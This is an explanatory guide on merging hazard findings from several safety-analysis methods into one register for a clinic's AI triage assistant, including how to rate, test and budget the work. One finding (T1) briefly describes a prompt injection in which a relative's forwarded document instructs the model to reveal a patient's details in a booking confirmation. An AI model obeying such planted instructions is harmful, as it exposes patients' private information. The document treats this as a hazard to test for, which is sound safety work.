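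Mallya compares the methods' outputs, not how much each method finds, and her mapping applies only when both methods analyse the system at the same level. The clinic's analyses were at different levels. F1, in which the assistant rates an urgent message as routine, is a failure of the language model. S2, in which an urgent message is not escalated, is the nurse's failure to give a command. By Mallya's mapping, the STPA counterpart of F1 would be a wrong rating by the assistant. F1 and S2 match only in the mapping's row for effects and hazards, so the clinic has to rewrite its findings to show the hazard.

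The procedure below has six steps. Its parts come from published mergers and ordinary safety practice, but there seems to be no published test of the whole sequence.

### Step 1: one record for each finding

For each finding, the team fills in the same six fields: the source, the cause, the hazard, the harm, who is harmed, and any existing safeguard. These are four of the clinic's 14 records.

| | F1 | S2 | L1 | T1 |
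|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | FMEA | STPA | Interview | Threat modelling |
| Cause | A patient plays down her symptoms | The nurse thinks the label alerts the doctor, who is waiting for her call | The connector fetches the records of two people who share an account | A relative forwards a document containing instructions to the model |
| Hazard | The clinic treats an urgent message as if it could wait | The clinic treats an urgent message as if it could wait | A draft reply contains details from another patient's record | A booking confirmation gives the patient's own details to someone who may not see them |
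| Harm | Late treatment, possibly death | Late treatment, possibly death | Loss of privacy | Loss of privacy |
| Who is harmed | The patient who wrote | The patient who wrote | The other patient | The patient the message is about |
| Existing safeguard | A nurse who reads routine messages in time | A patient who writes again or telephones | A nurse who reads the draft | None |

The person who reported a finding should check how it was recorded, because rewriting can change the meaning. Robbins and colleagues noticed in their pilot studies that stakeholders, developers and AI specialists used different terms and had different priorities, and they consider it critical to clarify the terms. For example, a nurse may say "urgent" to mean "today", while the technician takes it to mean the highest value in a data field.

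The team writes "unknown" in any field it can't fill in. After the interview, the cause of L1 was unknown. The team then found a possible cause in the HAZOP, the shared portal account, and can now add it to the nurse's original worry. The practice manager mistakenly pasting a real reply into the assistant's instructions is a second possible cause and belongs in the same field.

### Steps 2 and 3: merge duplicates and link the rest

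In the second step, the team compares the records in pairs to separate true duplicates from findings that share only a cause or a harm. For each pair, the team can ask whether the clinic could settle both findings by passing a single test. If so, the team merges them in the third step and keeps both labels. If not, it keeps them separate and records a link between them.

F4 and T3 are duplicates because in both, a draft gives a dose that is not in the record. A guide word led to F4, and a tester found T3 in a long conversation. A test with long conversations and doses in several forms would cover both.

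The merged entry must keep the details of T3, including the finding that the dose checker looks only for amounts in milligrams. The clinic's fault tree assumed that the checker misses one wrong dose in 50, which gave an estimate of about 0.4 patients a year acting on a dose the model made up. If a quarter of the doses in drafts are in tablets, the checker misses all of those and one in 50 of the others, or 26.5% altogether, and the estimate rises to about five patients a year. If the practice manager had deleted T3 as a repeat of F4, the fault tree would still contain the old figure.

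**F1 and S2** are also duplicates, though this is a closer decision and keeping two entries would lose little. Their causes and remedies differ, since better ratings would not help a nurse who thinks the doctor already knows. But the hazard is the same, and a test that follows urgent messages from the portal to a clinician's telephone call would reveal either problem. The clinic keeps the separate test of the assistant's ratings inside the merged entry so that, if the longer test fails, staff can find out whether the rating or the call was at fault.

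**L2** (worse ratings for patients who write in a second language) stays separate from F1 and has its own limit. Although it looks like a special case of F1, the same test would not be enough to assess it, because the overall miss rate can be acceptable even when the rate for this group is much higher.

F3 and S3 both leave patients without an answer. In F3, the connector discards their messages, and in S3, the messages wait in a growing backlog. Hiring another nurse would shorten the backlog but would not help with the discarded messages. The two are linked because discarded messages can be missing from the backlog count.

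F2, the out-of-date medication list, may lead the patient to take the wrong dose, as may F4 and T3. In F2, however, the draft matches the list it was given, and a test in which the record never changes would not reveal the problem.

After two mergers, the clinic has 12 entries.

### What the clinic would lose by merging L1 and T1

L1 and T1 are the most tempting pair to merge, because both expose a patient's private information to someone who shouldn't have it. MITRE's Landscape would make merging them more tempting, because it lists "confidentiality" under both "secure" and "private", and Ward and colleagues' table maps both entries to the same two headings in NIST's framework.

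Suppose the practice manager merges them and keeps the wording of L1, "a reply reveals another patient's data". The technician sets up a dummy mother and daughter who share an account, corrects the connector so that it fetches only one record, and checks several hundred drafts without finding a detail from the wrong record. The register now shows that the clinic has met the need. But the brother's forwarded document can still extract details of the patient the message is about, which L1 doesn't cover because they aren't another patient's data. The details also leave in a booking confirmation rather than a reply, and no nurse reads it.

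For T1, the clinic had already written a broader need, that no detail from a record reaches anyone without the right to see it. As worded, this covers both findings. But a tester would still have to choose which routes to try, and with only one entry in the register, they would probably try the more obvious one. Keeping the wording of T1 and dropping L1 would make the entry too narrow, because limiting booking reasons to a fixed list does not stop the connector from fetching two records.

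A false merge can therefore hide a hazard. A missed merge makes the list longer and can waste effort, for example if two people each redesign the dose checker, one for F4 and one for T3. It can also make a problem look more widespread than it is, because duplicate entries look like independent evidence. A missed merge is a nuisance, but someone can correct it later because both records still exist.

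This difference is a good reason to leave doubtful pairs separate. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, applies the same rule to a list of labels for language models' mistakes, with instructions to combine labels only if they clearly describe the same failure.

A team can also be too strict about which findings count as the same. *HomeGuard* (2026), on a safeguard for household robots, counts two hazard descriptions as a match only if the triggering objects, their properties and the category of hazard all agree. A spilled liquid and a boiling liquid do not match. This suits checking a prediction against a known answer. Under this rule, the clinic would keep all 14 entries, because the assistant triggers F1 while the nurse triggers S2, and the wrong dose comes from general medical writing in F4 but from the patient's sister in T3.

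### Step 4: rate everything afresh

The existing ratings are not comparable. F1 has three scores from 1 to 10 and a risk priority number, which is the product of those scores and so treats ranks as quantities. The interview ratings had five levels, the STPA had no ratings, and the clinic ranked T1 by impact alone. The team therefore discards these ratings and rates each merged entry on MITRE's five-level scales, using the yearly version for likelihood.

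The nurses, the practice manager and the medical director first rate the entries separately. Where they disagree, the register records both ratings and the reasons for them. For L2, the medical director chooses "low" (less than once a year) because he has never had a complaint. One nurse chooses "moderate" (one to ten times a year) because she phones such patients regularly.

Both ratings are defensible. If the clinic receives 1,000 urgent messages a year, 15% of them from second-language writers, and the assistant misrates four in 30 of those, it would misrate 20 a year. If the nurses fail to catch one in 20 of these in time, about one patient a year is in serious danger, which is on the border between the two levels. Averaging the ratings would hide their disagreement, which is the best evidence that the clinic needs to test this. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) similarly keeps the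 risk verdicts from an international standard, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act side by side instead of reconciling them.

T1 and T2 have no likelihood yet. T1's likelihood depends on what the brother wants and knows, and the number of patients who exaggerate (T2) will only become clear after launch. S1 and S4 cause no harm by themselves, so each gets the highest ratings among the entries it makes worse.

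| Entry | Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 + S2 | The clinic treats an urgent message as if it could wait | High | Moderate | Worse after S4; shares a harm with L2, F3, S3 and T2 |
| L2 | Ratings are worse for patients who write in a second language | Very high | Low or moderate (disputed) | Worse after S4 |
| F3 | The connector discards messages when the queue is full | High | Moderate | Makes the count in S3 too low |
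| S3 | Messages pile up and nobody adds nurses' hours | Very high | Moderate | Depends on a count that F3 distorts |
| T2 | Exaggerated messages push real emergencies down the list | High | No estimate yet | Adds to the delays in F1 + S2 |
| F4 + T3 | A draft gives a dose that is not in the record | High | Moderate | Worse with S1 and after S4; shares a harm with F2 |
| F2 | A draft relies on an old medication list | High | Moderate | Worse with S1; can also mislead the dose checker |
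| S1 | A nurse approves drafts without reading them | High | Moderate | Weakens the safeguard for F2, F4 + T3 and L1 |
| S4 | Nobody tests a new version of the model | Very high | Moderate | Can worsen F1 + S2, L2 and F4 + T3 |
| L1 | A draft contains another patient's data | High | Low | Worse with S1; shares a harm with T1 |
| T1 | A booking confirmation reveals a diagnosis | High | No estimate | Shares a harm with L1 |
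| L3 | Patients do not know that a machine drafts their replies | Low | Very high | None |

### Steps 5 and 6: write the needs and keep the links

For each hazard, the team then writes a need that a test can show to be met or unmet. The limits below are examples, and the clinic has to choose its own.

| Entry | Assurance need | Test |
|---|---|---|
| F1 + S2 | A clinician contacts the sender of at least 99% of urgent messages within an hour | Follow 299 urgent test messages from the portal to the call, with no failures; record the ratings separately |
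| L2 | The same limit holds for second-language writers alone | Repeat the test with 299 messages that such writers wrote |
| F3 | Every message reaches a nurse's list within 15 minutes, with or without a rating | Send dummy messages faster than the model company accepts them, and compare the portal's count with the list |
| S3 | The medical director sees the number and age of unanswered messages daily, and adds hours when any is more than two days old | Check the count against the portal, then create a backlog of dummy messages and see what he does |
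| T2 | The one-hour limit holds when 3% of the other senders exaggerate | Add six exaggerated messages a day to the first test |
| F4 + T3 | No draft with a dose missing from the record reaches a nurse without a warning | Put wrong doses into drafts by hand, in milligrams and in tablets; replay the long conversations 50 times each |
| F2 | The list behind a draft matches the record when the nurse approves it | Change a dummy patient's prescription between drafting and approval |
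| S1 | Nurses catch at least four out of five faulty drafts | Plant faulty drafts for dummy patients |
| S4 | No new version rates real messages before the clinic has repeated its tests | Compare the version numbers in the connector's log with the dates of the tests |
| L1 | A draft contains details from one patient's record only | Put a different invented word into each dummy record and search the drafts for strays |
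| T1 | A confirmation contains only a reason from the fixed list | Enter a dummy diagnosis in an appointment request by hand |
| L3 | Patients know that a machine drafts replies and a nurse approves them | Ask a sample of patients who wrote their last reply |

The limit for S1 comes from the fault tree, which uses the assumption that a nurse approves one wrong dose in five. If nurses approve a larger share, the estimate for F4 and T3 is too low as well.

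In the sixth step, the team checks that it can trace every need back to its findings and every finding to a need. In the clinic's register, each of the 14 labels appears exactly once in the first column. A missing label would mean that somebody had accidentally dropped a finding, and a repeated one would mean that two entries might rely on the same evidence.

The links are useful later, when people have forgotten the discussions. If a new technician suggests dropping the long conversations because the test takes hours, they can follow label T3 to the nurse's log of the sister's tablets. When the model company announces a new version, the practice manager can follow the links from S4 to the entries that the change could worsen and repeat the tests for those entries first.

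### One impact, several issues

The register shows the same pattern that Robbins and colleagues found in their pilots, where an impact can have several causes and an issue can have several impacts. Late treatment can come from F1 + S2, L2, F3, S3 or T2, and S4 alone can lead to late treatment and to wrong doses. Robbins and colleagues add that the paths between an issue and its impacts can differ in severity and likelihood, and that mitigations must account for this.

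A clinic that lists only impacts would see "late treatment" once and might think that one good safeguard is enough. But improving the assistant's ratings, for example, would leave four of the five paths largely or partly open. If the clinic lists only issues, it might rate S4 by the most common effect of a new version, perhaps clumsy phrasing, and overlook the rare case of a patient taking the wrong dose.

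The register also has to change after the team adds safeguards, as one of the pilots shows. The system was a robot that finds a patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. The team was particularly concerned about two hazards, mistaking one patient for another and getting lost, each of which could cause harm in several ways. The team redesigned the software so that a mistaken identity would require a series of unlikely, independent failures, and added a separate positioning system to check the robot's location. When the team repeated the analysis on the completed robot, it listed 58 risks, and the added parts had introduced new failure modes.

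The clinic's safeguards will also create new risks, on a smaller scale. Once booking reasons come from a fixed list, a patient with an unusual problem will appear as "other", and the doctor may set aside too little time. This risk belongs in the register as a new entry linked to T1.

### How MITRE merged about 50 frameworks

Ward and colleagues did something similar when they built the AI Assurance Landscape, but they merged published concepts instead of findings about one system. They collected about 50 documents containing an assurance scheme, chose the ten most comprehensive, and extracted a first list of concepts from two of them. These were NIST's framework and a 2020 review by Fjeld and colleagues, which had sorted 47 principles from 36 frameworks into eight themes.

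The lists from Fjeld and colleagues' review and from NIST overlap a great deal but group their items differently. The review combines safety with security, while NIST combines security with resilience and treats safety separately. The review groups transparency with explainability, and NIST groups it with accountability. The review puts accuracy under "professional responsibility", where an engineer would be unlikely to look for it.

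Ward and colleagues split grouped terms such as "security and resilience" into separate concepts, each with a working definition, and merged terms that named the same concept. When source documents gave no definition or defined two terms by reference to each other, the team consulted standards and academic literature. It recorded the source of every concept. It then added concepts from the other eight documents in the same way and grouped the result into categories.

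AI specialists reviewed the draft, and stakeholders tried it out. Finally, the team compared random samples of the remaining frameworks with the Landscape until it needed no further changes. This is a sensible stopping rule for merging documents, but Ward and colleagues do not report how many frameworks they sampled. They also gathered their sources in the first half of 2023, so the comparison could not cover concepts that appeared later.

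Some needs still recur after this work. "Transparent", for example, appears seven times, each with its own note. Ward and colleagues could have merged the seven entries, but then a clinic that had told patients how it uses their data might have ticked "transparent" without ever comparing its ratings between groups. The links to other frameworks do not preserve the distinctions between these notes, because all seven entries link to the same five themes in the review and the same seven headings in NIST's framework.

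### Maps between taxonomies

Other projects keep the original lists and record the connections between them. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source tools from IBM that do this with an ontology, a formal scheme of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. The ontology contains risks from IBM, NIST, the MIT AI Risk Repository and others, and stores the connections in a standard format. Organisations can add their own risks and mappings, so the clinic could connect its register to the published lists.

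In the atlas, IBM's entry for hallucination lists two related risks: "confabulation" in NIST's framework, another name for hallucination, and "overreliance" in a list from the security organisation OWASP, meaning that people trust the output too much. At the clinic, these correspond to F4, a made-up dose, and S1, a nurse who doesn't read the draft. F4 and S1 are related, but merging them would be a mistake. Bagehorn and colleagues do not report how many of the atlas's mappings are correct.

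Maps of this kind also need updating. In March 2025, the atlas had four categories, based on where a risk originates. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists five, including one for agentic risks. It also describes MIT's domain taxonomy as sorting risks by their consequences, so a team that compares headings from the atlas and MIT's taxonomy may be comparing a cause with a harm.

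*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* similarly criticises tables that match one framework's requirements to another's. These tables can fail without anyone noticing when the matched items differ in legal status, in whom they govern or in what they count as a risk. For example, a voluntary recommendation to document a model's limits may look the same as a legal duty to do so, but only breaching the legal duty can lead to a fine.

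*UGAF-ITS* (2026), a framework for AI in transport, reduces 154 obligations from the same three instruments to 12 controls and keeps links to the original clauses. The shorter list helps a company that wants to collect evidence once and show it to several authorities. The framework excludes items that engineers cannot turn into technical controls. A clinic that excluded such items would lose L3, and probably S3, because their remedies are a sentence in a letter and a staffing decision.

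### Matching by software

Fourteen findings make 91 pairs to compare, which three people can do in an afternoon. A full STPA might give the clinic 108 loss scenarios, which would make 5,778 pairs. For that many, a team would want software to suggest the likely matches.

The simplest way to merge findings is to match entries by the words they share. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compares STPA results that different language models produce for the same system. An early version compared identifiers and reported 100% disagreement when two models had given the same controllers different names. The later version removes common words, divides the number of words two entries share by the total number of distinct words across both, and treats pairs that score above 0.4 as matches.

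At the clinic, this method would match F4 with T3 but miss the other duplicate. "The assistant rates an urgent message routine" and "an urgent message is not escalated" share two words out of six, for a score of 0.33. Worse, "the assistant rates a routine message urgent" would score 1.0 against F1 because it has the same words, even though it is the opposite error. If the two were merged, the entry might include a limit on only one of them.

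Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, handle paraphrases better than word matching. In the same study, they found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches among losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. But no safety engineers had matched the entries by hand, so it is unclear how many of the extra matches were right.

Matching to a fixed list can also put a risk in a category that doesn't fit. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026) takes risks from companies' annual reports and assigns each one to the closest of 140 categories, even if none of them fits. The similarity score alone is not enough to detect the bad matches, so a language model checks the matches afterwards. S3 could easily be mismatched, since a general AI taxonomy may have no heading for a backlog that grows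 by ten messages a day.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) generated 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong with AI agents at work and used a language model to match them to an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks. The model could label a scenario "unmatched", which avoided forced matches. The researchers then looked for themes among the unmatched scenarios and reviewed these by hand to extend the taxonomy. The clinic's unmatched findings would be the ones most worth discussing.

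A few studies have measured how well language models sort risks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), GPT-4o sorted the negative effects of AI in news articles into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. It scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing labels. *Unmitigated?* (2026) used a model to label passages in which large companies acknowledge AI risks, choosing from the repository's 24 subdomains. The average overlap was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model's labels and a person's, and 0.48 to 0.64 between two people's labels. In *LITMUS* (2026), software linked uses of AI to risks and supporting literature, and its answers to three questions about these links agreed with human judgements in 129 of 146 cases. The human annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time.

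These results suggest that current models can sort risks about as consistently as people do, but people are not very consistent with 24 labels. Sorting risks by label is also easier than the clinic's task. L1 and T1 both belong under privacy, so a model that labelled every finding correctly would still put them together. Two findings that share a label are worth comparing, but the label alone is a poor reason to merge them.

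In *AspisAI* (2026), a model proposes links between the requirements of different standards. A fixed program accepts a link only if both requirements exist, the type of link is permitted, and the link agrees with NIST's published references. It flags the rest as probable hallucinations. The clinic could copy the first two checks, but nobody has published a reference list for its 14 findings, so a person's judgment has to replace the third. That person should record the reason for every merger, because a wrong merger also distorts any estimate of how many hazards the clinic has yet to find.

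## What thoroughness costs and when to stop

The clinic's register has 12 entries and probably still lacks some hazards. Another search might find a few of them, but the nurses who would take part also have 200 messages a day to answer. Before asking them, the practice manager needs some idea of how much time a search takes and how many hazards it is likely to add.

### What a search costs

Most of the cost is staff time, which is the number of people in a meeting multiplied by its length, plus preparation and writing up. A US Department of Energy handbook (DOE, 2004) contains estimates for industrial processes, taken from a 1992 guide by the Center for Chemical Process Safety. Every column of this table except the last is for a small, simple system.

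| Method | Preparation | Analysis | Writing up | Analysis of a large system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | 4–8 hours | 3–5 days |
| What-if | 4–8 hours | 4–8 hours | 1–2 days | 3–5 days |
| FMEA | 2–6 hours | 1–3 days | 1–3 days | 1–3 weeks |
| HAZOP | 8–12 hours | 1–3 days | 2–6 days | 1–4 weeks |
| Fault tree | 1–3 days | 5–10 days | 3–5 days | 3–7 weeks |

The whole team attends HAZOP meetings, but the leader and scribe do most of the preparation and write the report. Suppose five people meet for two six-hour days, and the leader and scribe each spend ten hours preparing and four six-hour days writing the report. The meetings take 60 person-hours, and the preparation and writing take 68.

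The length of the meetings depends on how many parts the system has. DOE expects an FMEA team to analyse two to four pieces of equipment an hour. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018) cites five HAZOP studies in which a node took about three hours on average and the first node took twice as long. By that rule, a HAZOP with *n* nodes takes 3(*n* + 1) hours. Turner's own records suggest that this estimate is about a third too high. An offshore oil project with 24 nodes took about 58 hours instead of 75, and a smaller platform with five nodes took 13 instead of 18. *Mathematical-model for HAZOP study time-estimation* (Khan and Abbasi, 1997) proposes a fuller model, because planning a HAZOP well requires knowing roughly how long it will last.

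The larger of Turner's two HAZOPs had 12 full-time participants, so it took about 700 person-hours, or 15 for each of its 46 recommendations. In the smaller one, 14 people spent 185 person-hours and wrote 201 worksheet entries. Only 104 of these were new, fully developed hazards, which works out to about 1.8 person-hours each. The others were partial copies, cross-references, or statements that the team had found no hazard.

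The rule of three hours per node would overestimate the time needed for the clinic's HAZOP, because a node in a chemical plant raises far more questions than one of the clinic's data flows. Turner's smaller study had about 40 entries per node, while the clinic has six questions per flow. Counting questions gives a better estimate. Turner's team completed about 17 entries an hour, so the clinic's 54 questions would take experienced people about three hours, and beginners might need six.

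DOE notes that if a node includes too much of the process, the team can overlook deviations, and if it includes too little, the study becomes tedious. Making nodes too small is the safer mistake, because the team is less likely to miss something.

The effort reported for STPA varies much more. The students in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment took just under two hours for a small system, while the two engineers in the Google pilot worked part-time for five months. Mylius suggests that an AI company start with one or two people and a single threat model, and compare the results with the hazards its current techniques have found. He estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. Health services have published little about how much effort these methods take. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*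 (Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of ways to find risks around surgery, and only three included numbers on feasibility. The studies that used HFMEA described it as time-consuming and demanding on staff.

### The clinic's budget

With assumed but plausible hours, the clinic's whole search looks like this.

| Work | People | Hours each | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
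| Map of the system | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Interview | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| STPA: 48 questions and 108 loss scenarios | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| HAZOP: 54 questions | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Threat modelling | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Fault tree for a wrong dose | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Red teaming | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Writing up the STPA and HAZOP | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Merging and rating | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | | | 168 |

This is about a month's work for one person. If one nurse attends everything except the writing up, that takes 44 hours of nursing time, enough to answer about 500 messages. So the search can start the kind of backlog described in finding S3, unless the medical director pays for extra hours.

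Testing for a risk can take longer than finding it. At 15 seconds each, clinicians would need more than 62 hours to sort the 15,000 messages for the first test of missed urgent ones. For L2, the clinic needs 299 urgent messages from patients who write in a second language. If 15% of urgent messages come from such patients, it would have to sort about 100,000 messages, or two years' worth. Asking second-language speakers to write test messages would take far less work, although invented messages may differ from those of frightened patients.

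A team that counts only the meetings will therefore underestimate the work, because each new hazard also needs a rating, a measurable limit, a test, and a repeat of that test whenever the model changes. This extra work is a reason to merge true duplicates before writing tests, but a poor reason to stop looking for hazards, since one that nobody finds can still harm a patient.

### How much each further search adds

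Suppose that every search has the same probability *p* of finding any given hazard. The probability that *n* independent searches all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected coverage is

coverage after *n* searches = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer used this curve in 1993 for usability testing, in which people try out software to find its problems. With *p* = 30%, the first search finds 30% of the hazards and the second adds 21 percentage points, but the fifth adds only seven.

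The curve is misleading if some hazards are much harder to find than others. Suppose half of them have a 50% chance of turning up in any one search and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is still 30%.

| Searches | Coverage if all hazards are equally hard to find | Coverage if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% |
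| 10 | 97% | 83% |

If the system has 100 hazards and all are equally hard to find, the fifth search finds seven new ones and leaves 17 unfound. In the mixed case, it finds five and leaves 31. A team that watches only the number of new hazards would wrongly think it was closer to the end in the mixed case. Almost all of the hazards remaining in that case are hard to find, and repeating the same search finds them slowly, so changing the method or the people is usually a better use of the next hours.

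The same reasoning helps a team choose between methods. Suppose that method A finds 50% of the hazards in 20 hours, B finds 40% in 10 hours and C finds 30% in 30 hours, and that the methods are independent.

| Method, in order of use | Hours | Points added | Total coverage | Points added per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 40 | 40% | 4.0 |
| A | 20 | 30 | 70% | 1.5 |
| C | 30 | 9 | 79% | 0.3 |

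Total coverage is 79% whatever order the methods are used in. But projects often run out of time, so starting with B is sensible because it has the highest coverage per hour, even though A finds more.

Whether C is worth its 30 hours depends on what it finds. If the system has 50 hazards, C adds four or five, at nearly seven hours each, while B needed half an hour for each of its hazards. Seven hours is a lot to spend finding an awkwardly worded draft. But the old medication list (F2), together with a dose checker that read the same list, would have led about five patients a year to act on a wrong dose, and finding that would be well worth 30 hours. The nine-point estimate for C also assumes that the methods are independent. If A and B both work from documents and C tests the running system, C will probably find things that A and B cannot, and add more than nine points.

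### Cutting the list

A team can also save effort after the search by dealing only with the largest risks. *Promoting patient safety through prospective risk identification* (Smith, Boult and Woods, 2010) reports a structured "what if" study of adult surgery under general anaesthetic in the UK, excluding the risks of the operation itself. Groups totalling 20 clinical staff, administrators and risk experts identified 102 risks and made 95 recommendations, which they prioritised by cost, ease and likely speed of implementation. They judged that the top 20 together covered about 75% of the total estimated risk.

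This is encouraging for a hospital that can't carry out 95 recommendations at once. However, the total includes only the risks the groups found, at the levels they estimated. If they overlooked a serious risk, the 20 recommendations cover less than 75% of the real total.

Such a cut can also remove a rare but severe hazard. Suppose the clinic scores its register by multiplying severity by likelihood, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and keeps the highest-scoring entries that together make up 75% of the total. If the clinic uses the medical director's rating for L2, the ten scored entries add up to 118, and the top seven make up 76% of that. L2, worse ratings for second-language writers, is not among them, although its severity is very high. L1, the leak of another patient's data, ranks below L3, which nobody expects to injure anyone. T1 and T2 have no likelihood rating, so they get no score and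 drop out without discussion.

If the clinic uses the nurse's rating instead, L2 ties for the highest score, so whether L2 stays on the list depends on one person's guess about likelihood. As with the list from the interview, it would be safer to keep every entry that could kill or seriously injure someone and cut only from the rest. This would save the clinic less work, because most of its entries are severe.

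### Estimating how many hazards remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A team can do the same with two lists of hazards, a technique called capture-recapture. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of hazards on both, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose a hospital has a larger version of the assistant, and two teams there list 30 and 24 hazards, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 24 hazards, or half. If it also found half of all hazards, there are 60 in total. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, so about 18 remain unfound.

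Because the overlap is small, chance alone has a large effect on the estimate. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 42 to 75, so the teams could have found everything or missed more than 30.

Matching errors can be worse. If the hospital missed four true matches because the teams described them differently, it would count eight hazards in common, estimate a total of 90, and conclude that 44 remained instead of 18. The London comparison of SWIFT and HFMEA has this problem. Its lists of 61 and 72 risks give an estimated total of about 260 if only the 17 full matches count, and about 160 if the 11 partial matches count too. Potts and colleagues' rough estimate of 190 is between the two.

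The estimate is valid only under certain conditions:

- The system stays the same between the two searches.
- Neither team sees the other's list.
- Both teams divide hazards equally finely.
- A hazard that one method finds easily is no more likely than any other to be on the second list.

Real searches often break the last condition. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, half easy to find and half hard, and each of two teams has the earlier 50% chance of finding each easy hazard and 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each team finds about 30, and about 13 are on both lists. The formula gives 69 hazards, so the teams would believe that 22 remained when the true number was 53. The estimate is too low when two methods find the same hazards easily, and too high when they have opposite strengths. The pair of methods that covers the most hazards therefore gives a poor estimate, though it errs on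 the side of caution.

Capture-recapture also cannot count hazards that neither method can find. For Sulaman and colleagues' comparison of STPA and FMEA, which found 22 and 19 distinct hazards with 11 in common, the formula gives a total of 38, with eight still to find. But neither list included any human error, and there could be dozens of such hazards without any change in the overlap.

The clinic's lists are too short for this method. FMEA and HAZOP produced four findings and STPA produced four, with one in common after the clinic merged F1 and S2, so the estimated total is 16. The merger was a close decision, and without it the overlap would be zero and the formula would give no estimate. A clinic of this size can treat a small overlap between two long lists as a warning that findings may be missing, but should not treat the estimate as a count.

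### Language models as cheap analysts

A language model can list candidate hazards in minutes, which makes it a tempting substitute when another team would be too expensive. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o carry out much of an adapted STPA for a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 groups of people with an interest in the application, they derived 145 losses and then 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model then merged them into 50 distinct hazards.

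Some of the 50 hazards would be easy to overlook, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. When Hong and colleagues examined what could go wrong if data scientists changed the model, the results included an upgrade without thorough analysis, which is close to the clinic's S4. But theirs is a position paper with one worked example, and they did not measure how many of the hazards were realistic or how many the model missed that a team of people would have found.

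Studies that check the quality of the output are less encouraging. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* compares four models with a reference analysis. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the reference, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, so a scenario can evidently resemble an expert's and still be wrong. The safeguards the models proposed were also mostly procedural, such as instructions to staff. At the clinic, these would add work for the nurse, whose attention is already the weak point in S1.

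In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and the functional resonance analysis method without help. They found weaknesses in both models' analyses, although ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive. *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* describes a more structured tool, in which engineers review a model's description of the system before the model proposes any hazards. In a limited manufacturing example, the tool produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less of the experts' time than a workshop, but its list was less complete than the experts' own.

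Whether this saves time depends on how long people take to check the output. Generating a worksheet with the cheapest of the four HAZOP models cost about one cent, so checking is nearly the whole expense. If a nurse needs two minutes to check each scenario and 19% to 37% are valid, she spends between five and 11 minutes per valid scenario, far less than the 1.8 person-hours that Turner's smaller team needed for each new hazard. But some valid scenarios may already be in the register. If only one valid scenario in ten is new to the clinic, each new one takes her between 54 and 105 minutes, which removes most of the advantage.

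None of these studies measured that share of new hazards, which is the main point of dispute. The objection is that a language model repeats hazards that people have already written about. It can suggest that an assistant might invent a dose or leak a record because many people have described such failures. It can't take into account that a mother and daughter share a portal account, or that the receptionist keeps the last morning slot free without marking it, unless somebody includes these facts in the description. A person who knows enough to include them has probably already half noticed the hazard.

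This objection is strong against using a model as the only analyst, but weaker against using one as an extra checklist. People forget well-known hazards too, and a model can remind them with little effort. Asking a second model is unlikely to help as much as asking a nurse, because models learn from much of the same text and probably miss many of the same things. If the clinic's analyst and assistant run on the same model, both may misunderstand the same things, such as how people describe chest pain in a second language.

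GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. The clinic can check this in an afternoon by giving a current model the system map and the list of losses, but not the register, and counting how many of the register's 12 entries it finds. The nurse and the technician then review everything else on the model's list and count the items that are both valid and new. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check on a water production system, in which system experts reviewed a model's HAZOP for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. A model that finds ten of the clinic's 12 entries and adds two new ones is worth using in the next search, after the human teams have finished their lists, but one that finds three and adds none is not.

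### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out, but then the amount of searching depends on the budget rather than the danger. Another common rule is to stop when a search finds nothing new. This works badly for hard-to-find hazards, as the discovery curve shows, and people can satisfy it by searching carelessly. Turner warns of a similar effect with the speed of HAZOPs, since a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A team under pressure to complete 17 entries an hour can do so by writing "no hazard" more often.

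The clinic should decide when to stop by asking whether more analysis could change what it does. DOE sorts risks into those that clearly need a change, those that clearly don't, and borderline ones that deserve closer study through inspections, interviews, past records or a quantitative fault tree. In T1, a relative extracts a diagnosis through a booking confirmation. A fixed list of booking reasons would take the technician perhaps a day to add. Studying how often relatives might try to extract a diagnosis would take longer and would not change the decision, so the clinic should add the list and stop analysing.

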